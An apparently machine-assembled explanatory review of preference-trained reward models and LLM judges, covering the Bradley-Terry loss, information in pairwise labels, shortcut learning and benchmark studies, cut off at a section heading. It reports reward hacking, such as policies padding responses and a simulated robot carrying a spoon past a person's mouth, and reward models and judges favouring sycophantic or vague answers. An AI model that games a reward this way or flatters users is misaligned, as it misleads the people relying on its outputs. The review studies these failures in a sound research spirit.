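# Preference-trained reward models and LLM judges: do pairwise labels carry enough meaning to generalise?

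## Reward models, preference labels and LLM judges

A reward model rates responses to a prompt. Developers use its ratings to train another model, usually the language model behind a chatbot, or to pick the best of that model's outputs. The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as a method for problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a tactful letter, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. RLHF converts many such choices into a score that a training algorithm can increase.

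The basic method has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use the language model to generate answers to many prompts, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy.

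### From a preference to a trained model

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a prompt with two responses to compare. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. If an annotator picks A, the dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. This record is a pairwise label, and it doesn't include the reason for the choice. An annotator who picked A because the prompt asked for exactly two species would leave the same record as one who picked it because it was shorter.

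Some collection schemes also ask annotators how strongly they prefer the winner, but according to Lambert, developers most often reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected". The Llama 2 team used the strength of preference in training, and the Llama 3 team removed it when the gains shrank at larger scale. Developers also convert rankings of longer lists into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI used rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, each of which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also includes automatic correctness checks and the judgements of other language models among the sources of labels.

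During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model trained on these records scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the starting model, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. This difference is usually measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

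A reward model can also be used without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call this the most common selection strategy that relies on a model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

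Training and selection both favour whatever the scorer rates highly, including responses it overrates. If longer responses won most of the labelled comparisons, length becomes a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what makes a response better. A reward model that has learned this shortcut will give longer responses higher scores, and a policy trained on those scores will learn to pad. Reward hacking is when a policy earns high reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Best-of-N selection has a similar problem, since a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. The penalty for drift limits how far a policy can exploit an error in the reward model, but it does not correct the error.

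### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard way to turn pairwise labels into scores goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that observed choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. For a reward model that gives the chosen response a score c and the rejected response a score r, the probability that the chosen response wins is

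P = 1 / (1 + e^(r − c))

and the training loss for that pair is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, −ln P. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small on average over all the labelled pairs.

Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.2, and the annotator chose A. The difference is 1, so P is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B, the probability of the observed choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to 1 − P. This factor is 0.27 at a difference of 1 but only 0.05 at a difference of 3, where P is 0.95, so pairs that the model already confidently ranks as the annotator did have almost no further influence.

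Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss do not change. The loss constrains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 6.2 means nothing by itself, and both responses may be bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. It also treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without assuming that human values lie on a single scale.

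### Four designs

Developers build a scalar reward model from an ordinary language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They replace the layer that makes those predictions with a small layer that takes the network's internal state at the last token and outputs one number. They then train the result, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model scores one response at a time, given the prompt, in a single pass through the network. Many papers call it a "discriminative reward model".

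A prompted judge is a language model that evaluates responses by following an instruction, without being trained for the task. Lambert reprints a widely copied instruction from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. Under this instruction, the judge must be impartial and weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other factors, without favouring a response for its length or position. It must give a short explanation and a final verdict of A, B or C, where C means a tie. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes three formats for judging: rating one response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10, choosing between two responses, and ranking a whole list.

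Generative reward models are judges that are trained for the task and give their verdict as text. In the simplest version, the text is a single letter. Mahan and colleagues show the model a prompt and two responses and train it by ordinary next-token prediction to output the letter of the better one. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" indicate its confidence in the verdict. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a one-letter verdict with a Bradley-Terry-style loss computed on the two letters, and add a term that penalises probability on other tokens. Although these models technically output text, they write no reasons and need only one pass through the network, as a scalar model does.

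A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On the ocean question, the trained judge of Mahan and colleagues first marked A down for lack of depth and credited B with more detail. It then noted that B named three species when two were requested, and chose A. The same underlying model, prompted without the training, wrote that B's fuller list could be more helpful. Since a judge of this type may reason differently each time, the researchers sampled 32 judgements per pair and took the majority verdict. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) fix the steps of the reasoning in advance. Their judge lists the differences between two responses, separates the material ones from the immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion, and then names a winner.

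Scalar models rate one response and the single-letter models compare two, while prompted judges and reasoning judges exist in both forms. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm needs a number for every response. A judge that can only compare must work through pairs, and eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the number of judgements grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every response with a single fixed reference can avoid this. If p is the judge's probability that a response beats the reference, then ln(p / (1 − p)) is the score difference that the Bradley-Terry model would assign, as Mahan and colleagues point out. A probability of 0.73 corresponds to a difference of 1, as in the example above.

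There are also mixed designs. Liu and colleagues describe one called CLoud, which writes a critique of a response and then produces a number through a separate output layer.

### The disputed claim

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that a pairwise label leaves out which qualities decided the comparison and how much each counted. A scalar model has to fill that gap with patterns from the whole dataset, and they say it tends to rely on easily seen features, such as detail or a polite tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly objects that an annotator's combined judgement of helpfulness, correctness, safety and clarity is compressed into the one comparison the model receives. The critics conclude that models trained on pairwise labels alone will do poorly on material unlike their training data, and that judges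 which reason in words before deciding will do better.

The argument conflates what the training signal contains, what form the output takes, and where the model's knowledge comes from, although these can vary separately.

The training signal may be labels alone or labels with reasons, and a model that writes reasons has not necessarily learned from any. Wang and colleagues split a reasoning judge's output into two factors, the probability of the critique and the probability of the verdict given that critique. The common training method checks only the verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that even when the dataset includes a written rationale for the preference, a reward for the correct verdict does not use it. Many reasoning judges therefore learn from labels alone, as scalar models do. If those labels carry too little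 meaning to teach scalar models the right lesson, the same should be true for these judges. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can learn a shortcut and then make up plausible criteria to justify it. A model can also learn from reasons without writing any. To extend a limited supply of human critiques, Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model that outputs only a number, using scores derived from how closely a judge's critique matched a human one.

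The single-letter design helps isolate the effect of output form because it falls between the scalar model and the reasoning judge. If a single-letter model and a reasoning judge with the same base model and labels performed differently, that would suggest the written reasoning was responsible. A difference between a scalar model and a single-letter model would have to come from the scalar model's new output layer or from its receiving the responses singly rather than side by side, since neither model writes out reasoning.

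Knowledge is the hardest of the three to hold constant. Every design here starts with a language model that has already learned a great deal in pretraining. A prompted judge relies on that knowledge, and on any later general training, without learning from preference labels for the task. A scalar model inherits the same knowledge, but its new output layer starts untrained and must learn from the labels how to turn the network's internal state into a score. Published comparisons often change the base model along with the design. In Chen and colleagues' results table, the scalar entries include models built on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while most of the rival generative models use the newer Qwen3-8B. Their own judge also learned from structured evaluations written by a far larger model, with 397 billion parameters. A gap between rows of such a table may reflect the reasoning, the base model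 or the larger model's evaluations. Mahan and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. They use Llama 3.1 8B as the common base, and the trained models in their main comparison all learn from the same 61,000 pairs of general instruction data, UltraFeedback.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data that differs from it. Mahan and colleagues tested their UltraFeedback-trained models both ways, first on pairs held back from UltraFeedback and then on RewardBench, which other people had assembled for other purposes. *GRAM* (2025), a study of generative reward models, does the same with 1,000 examples held back from the Unified-Feedback dataset and 3,000 examples from RewardBench.

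The terms describe a relation between two sets of data, so the same benchmark may resemble one model's training data but not another's. Liu and colleagues mention differences such as new subject areas, harder questions and differently formatted reasoning. Reinforcement learning adds another, because the policy changes as it trains and may begin to produce responses unlike any that the annotators compared. A good in-distribution result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will work well in use. It can also be hard to interpret. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy on older preference test sets reaches a maximum of between 60 and 70 per cent, because the annotators disagreed with one another.

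Five benchmarks, or standard test sets, recur in the literature on this dispute.

- RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses to each of 2,985 prompts, in ordinary chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning. The better response usually wins for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false fact in the other, and guessing scores 50 per cent.
- RewardBench 2 asks for the one right response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. Its 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unseen questions from real users, cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and a sixth part, with a scoring rule of its own, contains questions that have several equally good answers.
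- RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content and resistance to style, as *RM-Bench* (2024) explains. Each prompt has three better and three worse responses, in a concise, a detailed and a heavily formatted style. This gives nine comparisons, and *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the "hard" ones as those in which the better response has the plainer style.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests agreement with a varied body of human preferences and with verifiable correctness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced it, puts its size at 18,593 prompts and reports checking its scores against the results of actual RLHF training.
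- JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick out the objectively correct response in difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Benchmark scores for different designs do not always come from the same procedure. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each LLM judge in two ways, by having it choose the best of four responses and by having it rate each response separately, and reported the better result. Scalar models can only rate responses separately.

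## The case that a pairwise label says too little

Critics make two arguments. The first is that a label contains very little information, so even a large dataset conveys little about what people value. The second is that the same labels can fit several different accounts of what makes a response better, and the training loss doesn't favour the right one. Papers often conflate these problems, but they need different remedies. More labels should help with the lack of information, but more labels of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity.

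### The information in a label

A pairwise label records whether the first response is better than the second, so it contains at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robots, starts from this limit and argues that each comparison supplies so little information that many causal explanations of the preference remain indistinguishable.

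Annotator error lowers the figure further. If an annotator picks the truly better response with probability q, the label contains

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits about which response that is. This comes to 0.53 bits when annotators are right 90 per cent of the time, 0.19 bits at 75 per cent, and nothing at 50 per cent. The 61,000 labels in UltraFeedback would contain at most about 11,500 bits if they matched the true preference 75 per cent of the time. That is less than 1.5 kilobytes, or about half a page of plain text.

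Wang and colleagues develop the ambiguity strand more formally. They assume that every comparison involves a list of qualities, such as accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, and a list of weights for them. Both lists depend on the prompt and on the two responses. In a factual question, accuracy should have a weight near 1 and politeness a weight near 0. The ideal score is the weighted sum

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

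where each z measures one quality and each w is its weight. The label records only which response had the larger sum, and countless sets of weights would produce the same winner.

A scalar model has to infer how to weight each quality from other comparisons, which may have been decided by different qualities. Wang and colleagues add that some qualities are hard to observe. Checking a mathematical solution requires working through it, and a model that does not do this is likely to reward detail instead of correctness. They conclude that Bradley-Terry models suit only qualities that matter everywhere and are easy to observe, such as style and politeness.

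The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A scalar model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it could learn from many examples that factual questions call for accuracy and letters of condolence for tact. The loss allows this, and the argument shows only that the loss does not require it. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do it in practice.

### An example with accuracy and length

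Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs in which one response is accurate and the other is not. The annotators care only about accuracy and make no mistakes, but every accurate response also happens to be long and every inaccurate one short.

Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the preferred response is accurate and long, and the other is inaccurate and short. One reward model gives 3 points to an accurate response and 0 to an inaccurate one. Another ignores accuracy and gives 3 points to a long response and 0 to a short one. Both rank every pair correctly, with a score difference of 3 and a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.049 per pair. Testing them on more pairs from the same source would not distinguish them. But on another 100 pairs, where the preferred response is accurate and short and the other is inaccurate and long, the accuracy model ranks every pair correctly and the length model gets every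 one wrong.

A real model would probably use both features. Let its score be a × accuracy + b × length, where each feature is either 1 or 0. The score difference on every training pair is a + b, so the loss depends only on this total, not on how it is split between accuracy and length. If both weights start at zero, each training step raises them by the same amount, and the model ends up with a = b. On the reversed pairs the difference is a − b, which is then zero, so the model does no better than chance.

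The outcome is worse if the network represents length more strongly than accuracy. If the length feature is 2 for a long response and 0 for a short one, each training step raises b twice as fast as a, so b = 2a. On the reversed pairs the difference is a − 2b, or −3a, and the model ranks all of them wrongly even though it gives accuracy a positive weight. This is one reason shortcuts tend to be features that a network can detect easily.

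Hwang and colleagues give an example in which a robot arm has to pick up a box large enough for toys. The annotator always sees a large red box and a small blue one, and always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly using colour alone. If it is later given a large blue box and a small red one, it may score the small red one higher.

### More labels or different pairs

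Accuracy and length predict the same winner in every pair in the accuracy example, so the 100 labels can't show which explanation is right, even though they contain up to 100 bits and choosing between two explanations takes only one. A million more pairs from the same source would not help. One correctly labelled pair in which accuracy and length predicted different winners would be enough, at least for an ideal learner that considered only these two explanations.

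A small set of labels can still show which criterion annotators use, even when annotator error reduces the information in each label to 0.19 bits. Suppose the developer knows that annotators judge by either accuracy or length, and that their labels match that criterion 75 per cent of the time. The developer collects 20 reversed pairs, and the accurate response wins 15 of them. Each of those 15 labels is three times as probable if the annotators judge by accuracy, and each of the other five is three times as probable if they judge by length. Together, the 20 labels are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable if the annotators judge by accuracy than if they judge by length.

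The number of rival explanations is also a smaller obstacle than it seems. Picking one explanation out of a million takes about 20 bits. At 0.19 bits per label, that requires a little over 100 labels in the ideal case, where every pair splits the remaining explanations evenly. Real preference datasets fall far short of that ideal, but they have tens or hundreds of thousands of labels.

The same argument explains why a written reason can be valuable. In the accuracy example, "because it is accurate" distinguishes between two possible explanations, so it carries at most one bit, like the label, but it is more useful because it identifies which feature mattered. Hwang and colleagues use this in their remedy, training the robot's reward model on short stated reasons alongside the labels.

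*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses ties. It builds on earlier theoretical work led by Moya, which found that a model can keep relying on irrelevant features even with unlimited preference data. The theory covers DPO, which trains a policy directly on labelled pairs, in a simplified setting where a response's implied score is a weighted sum of its features. In that setting, a model relies on an irrelevant feature either because the feature is itself more common among the winners or because it varies together with a feature that matters and so shares its predictive power. Both are properties of how the pairs were collected, so more pairs from the same source would not remove them.

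The remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features, and to choose each winner by coin toss. These labels contain no information about quality, but they still correct the model. A model that always scores the longer response higher will be wrong about half of these pairs, and the loss on them is lowest when both responses get the same score. In the accuracy example, ties between long and short responses would push b towards zero and leave a free to grow.

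Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and that the most useful ties tend to be those with the largest score difference. In their experiments, which included large language models, choosing ties this way reduced the reliance about as much as choosing them at random, but with fewer ties. The useful information comes from whoever constructs the pair and knows that the responses are equally good.

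Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training can recover preferences that fit its assumptions, but only over the comparisons the data covers. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the factors behind a preference can in theory be identified from the data, even without a measure of the irrelevant ones.

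The argument about quantity is therefore weaker than the one about ambiguity, which depends on how often rival explanations predict the same labels in real preference data, and on which explanation the model then learns.

### Early evidence from simulated robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots for what they call the first systematic study of this failure. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known formula for the true reward, so the researchers could produce error-free labels and later check the trained policy against that reward.

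For each task they generated 324 runs of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of runs and trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
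|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the failures came from the reward rather than the training algorithm. In Feeding, almost every run in the data approached the mouth from the front, so getting closer to the mouth nearly always meant moving further in the same direction. The reward model learned to reward that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, high arm speed was slightly more common in good states than in bad ones, and the policy learned to spin the arm as fast as it could.

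When Tien and colleagues increased the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs, the success rate rose from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher, from 0 to 1 per cent in Itch Scratching and from 6 to 60 per cent in Feeding. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, the reward model was wrong with 780 pairs but roughly right with 7,140 or more. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly. In a preliminary test, they also collected new labels on the policy's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but the failure persisted.

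The number of labels in this study overstates how much information they contain. The labels were error-free and came from a single formula, so most of them follow from the others. If run A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A complete ranking of 324 runs contains only about 2,240 bits. The runs also all came from the same expert with different amounts of noise, so they missed large parts of the possible behaviour.

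The reward models were small networks that started with no knowledge of the world, which limits what the results imply for language models. In Itch Scratching, the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the right spot. Performance rose sharply, although the labels still gave only a winner. The network had been unable to build that concept from positions and forces, whereas a language model already has many such concepts from pretraining. The warning about testing still applies to language models, because a reward model can rank 97 per cent of familiar pairs correctly and still be a poor target for optimisation.

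### What language reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for shortcuts in scalar reward models trained on real conversations. One of their two datasets, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 chat models. The other, COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and in each pair the same chat model wrote both responses.

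The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, as a reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the annotator's choice received from models that trained on the pair with the average from models that did not. If the first average is 0.9 and the second is 0.4, the difference is 0.5, which suggests that the models could get the pair right only by memorising it. The researchers described each response by 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They then fitted a separate model to see which differences between the two responses, and which facts about the annotators and chat models, predicted the results.

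In PRISM, the strongest predictor was the identity of the chat models that wrote the responses. The reward models had learned to associate the style of certain chat models with high scores. Reward models that had not trained on a pair did much worse on it when the winning response came from a less popular chat model. The association is partly sound, since people did tend to prefer those chat models, but it is less useful for judging a particular response and of little use for judging a chat model that was not in the data.

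On COMMUNITY, reward models did badly on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these people did not differ from the rest in their English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them, however, were recruited in a second wave meant to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models were memorising a trait of this group from its prompts and preferences.

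In both datasets, the reward models tended to favour longer or more complex responses on unseen pairs, and favoured compliance with the request over refusal. They usually had to memorise the pairs whose labels went the other way. In PRISM, many of the pairs with the largest gap between seen and unseen performance had a very brief winning response, sometimes a single word. Sycophancy had little influence overall, although the reward models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the winning response adopted the user's framing without question.

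The reward models also memorised pairs that they should not have needed to memorise. The annotators' strength of preference predicted performance much better on seen pairs than on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues would expect the opposite from a good reward model, which should handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise the close ones. They suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss causes the pattern. A model can cut the loss on a pair it already ranks correctly from 0.31 to 0.05 by widening the score difference from 1 to 3, without learning anything that improves a ranking. The researchers used strength of preference in training for PRISM, which may partly explain the pattern there, but they did not use it for COMMUNITY.

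These results are associations, and the estimates for unseen pairs come from only five reward models each. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. The study did not train LLM judges on the same data, so it documents shortcuts in scalar models but does not show that another design would avoid them.

Some of the preference for length may not come from the labels at all. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, after randomly swapping the winner and loser in a share of the pairs. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of the pairs swapped (the paper uses a different symbol for each coefficient, so the two may not be directly comparable). Swapping half of the pairs makes the labels pure noise that does not favour long responses,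 so the remaining preference for length presumably comes from the pretrained network or the training procedure. This gives the quantity strand some support, since length appears to affect scores more as the labels become less informative.

### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

The same ambiguity can lead a reward model to neglect the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model, on pairs from two of its training datasets. They replaced the prompt in each pair with other prompts from the same dataset and scored the responses again. The score differences remained centred on their original values, so a response that had scored higher than the other for the original prompt tended to do so by a similar amount for an unrelated one.

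Mao and colleagues attribute this to the structure of preference data. There are so many possible responses that a given pair normally occurs with only one prompt. A model can therefore fit the label from the two responses alone, and it is never trained on a case where a different prompt reverses their ranking.

To measure the problem, they divide the score difference for a pair into two parts that add up to the total. The prompt-free part is the preference that the model would have if it did not know the prompt, and the prompt-related part is what knowing the prompt adds. If D(x) is the score difference with prompt x, the prompt-free part d is the number that makes

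average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^(d − D(x))) = 1/2

where the average gives more weight to prompts that are likelier to have produced the two responses. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and the score difference is 3 with the pair's own prompt and 1 with the other. Then d is 2, and the pair's own prompt adds only 1. The calculation needs no additional reward model, since a computer can find d by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

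The researchers used this measure to change the order of training. At each step, the method updates the reward model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free part and puts the others back for possible later use. When a pair has a large prompt-free part, the model already ranks it correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so training on it would mostly strengthen the existing bias.

The first test of the method used a dataset built to contain a length shortcut, in which the longer response won 80 per cent of the pairs. A Llama 3.2 1B reward model scored 50.6 on RewardBench with ordinary training, barely better than guessing, and 55.8 with the new order of training. The pairs in which the shorter response won did contain information that separates length from quality, and the new method made more use of it. On the harder chat questions, however, accuracy rose only from 29.8 to 31.1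 per cent, still far worse than guessing.

The results were better on ordinary data. With 300,000 pairs from a public collection, the average RewardBench score rose from 72 to 82 per cent for a Llama 3 8B model and from 66 to 75 per cent for a Mistral 7B model. The researchers added no labels or reasons. Ordinary training had evidently not used all the information in the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the labels contain too little of it.

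Another of their experiments shows that adding informative pairs can make a reward model worse. The researchers copied preference pairs, reversed the labels, and added an instruction to the prompt to make the response as short or as long as possible, whichever suited the former loser. The same two responses then appeared under two prompts with opposite labels, so a model could get both right only by using the prompt. Ordinary training on the original and new pairs together gave a RewardBench average of 46.4, compared with 52.0 for training on the original pairs alone. The reward model had learned the simple length rule in the new pairs and come to favour the responses that had originally lost. The new training order raised the average to 51.6. Data that can in principle separate two explanations may therefore fail to do so if the training procedure favours the easier one.

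Mao and colleagues note that splitting the score into a sum of two parts may not suit every reward model or dataset. The parts are estimates, and the researchers do not consider the prompt-related part accurate enough to use as a score by itself.

### Surface features and a repair

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of responses designed to differ in one of five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each pair, a language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should have been similar in each. Each feature had 100 queries, and the human preference for each pair was the majority vote of three people.

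The researchers tested four scalar reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork preference data. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for the human judges, who slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which clearly favoured them. Across all the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The exception was list formatting, where the reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but most people preferred it too, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of pairs.

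Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one response used a list, it had won 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it had won 54.4 per cent of the time, a small imbalance compared with the trained models' strong preference for jargon. The researchers suggest that training magnifies slight patterns in the data. In the original pairs, features like jargon also occur together with others that the researchers did not control, so the responses containing jargon may have won for other reasons. The same problem arises in the accuracy example, where a feature gets credit for a quality that happens to accompany it.

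The researchers gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, and prompted them to act as judges. They preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. They also differed from people on length and vagueness. This kind of bias can therefore arise without scalar output or Bradley-Terry training.

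Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models with new pairs. They took training examples in which neither response had the feature in question and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to add it. The original winner was still labelled the winner, so in the new pairs the feature appeared only in losing responses, which counteracts the pattern in the original data. They mixed these with some ordinary preference pairs and trained the reward models further on both.

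Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The gap between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The researchers describe these increases as overcorrection, because the reward models had not originally favoured those two features more than people did.

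The repair is as much evidence for choosing better pairs as it is evidence against pairwise labels. Each new example is an ordinary pairwise label, and the reward models are still scalar. The researchers changed only which responses the model compared, and that corrected a large part of the error for vagueness and jargon.

Its weakness is that somebody has to name the shortcut first. By 2025, length, lists and flattery were widely suspected shortcuts, so researchers could write instructions to exaggerate each of them. Nobody would have suspected the recruitment wave in COMMUNITY, and it is unclear what a pair designed to correct it would look like.

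## The case that a reasoning judge supplies what the label lacks

Advocates of reasoning judges hope that these judges can avoid relying even on shortcuts that nobody has identified. A language model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text about accuracy, relevance and harm, and they argue that writing out a judgement leads the model to apply what it learned from that text to the two responses it is comparing.

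### Knowledge the model already has

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that judging a response requires working out which criteria apply, trading them off and imagining the response's consequences. Their judge, also called RM-R1, first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. For chat, it writes criteria for that question, weights each one, justifies the weights and then compares the responses.

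In one RM-R1 example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A only lists eleven symptoms, while response B explains the disease and describes seven. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40 per cent, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10. It marked two of A's items, vision loss and painful skin lesions, as not typical of the disease and chose B, as the annotators had. A pairwise label leaves out weights like these, and the judge produced them for this question without having to infer them from other pairs.

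Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, describe the training of their judge, Con-J, as "eliciting what the LLM already knows". They also give a more formal argument, in which training minimises

data loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for the model's parameters, θ₀ for their values at the start, and λ for how strongly training holds them near that start. If pretraining has already brought the parameters close to those of an ideal judge, staying near the start protects the model from biases in the preference data. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, an earlier version of the paper, add that an ideal judge would need more knowledge of the world than preference data can provide. A scalar model benefits less, they argue, because its output layer starts from random values.

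This motivates using a judge but doesn't prove that a judge is better, because the new output layer is only a tiny part of a scalar model. The argument also depends on the claim that a judge makes better use of the knowledge both models share by putting it into words.

### Training on verdicts

Many developers train reasoning judges with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The judge is the policy being trained, and the pairwise label provides the reward in place of a reward model.

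Suppose annotators preferred response A to response B. The judge reads the prompt and both responses and writes eight judgements, which differ because it samples its words at random. Five end in a verdict for A and three in a verdict for B. A simple program extracts each verdict, ignoring the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

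advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct judgement therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each incorrect one (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −1.29. The algorithm makes every token in the five correct judgements more probable and every token in the other three less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It limits the size of each step and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then moves on to the next pair.

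Rare verdicts have the most influence. If only one of the eight judgements is correct, its advantage is +2.65, while each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so the pair has no effect, even when all eight are wrong. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry loss produces its largest updates on pairs that the model confidently misranks.

### How four judges learned to reason

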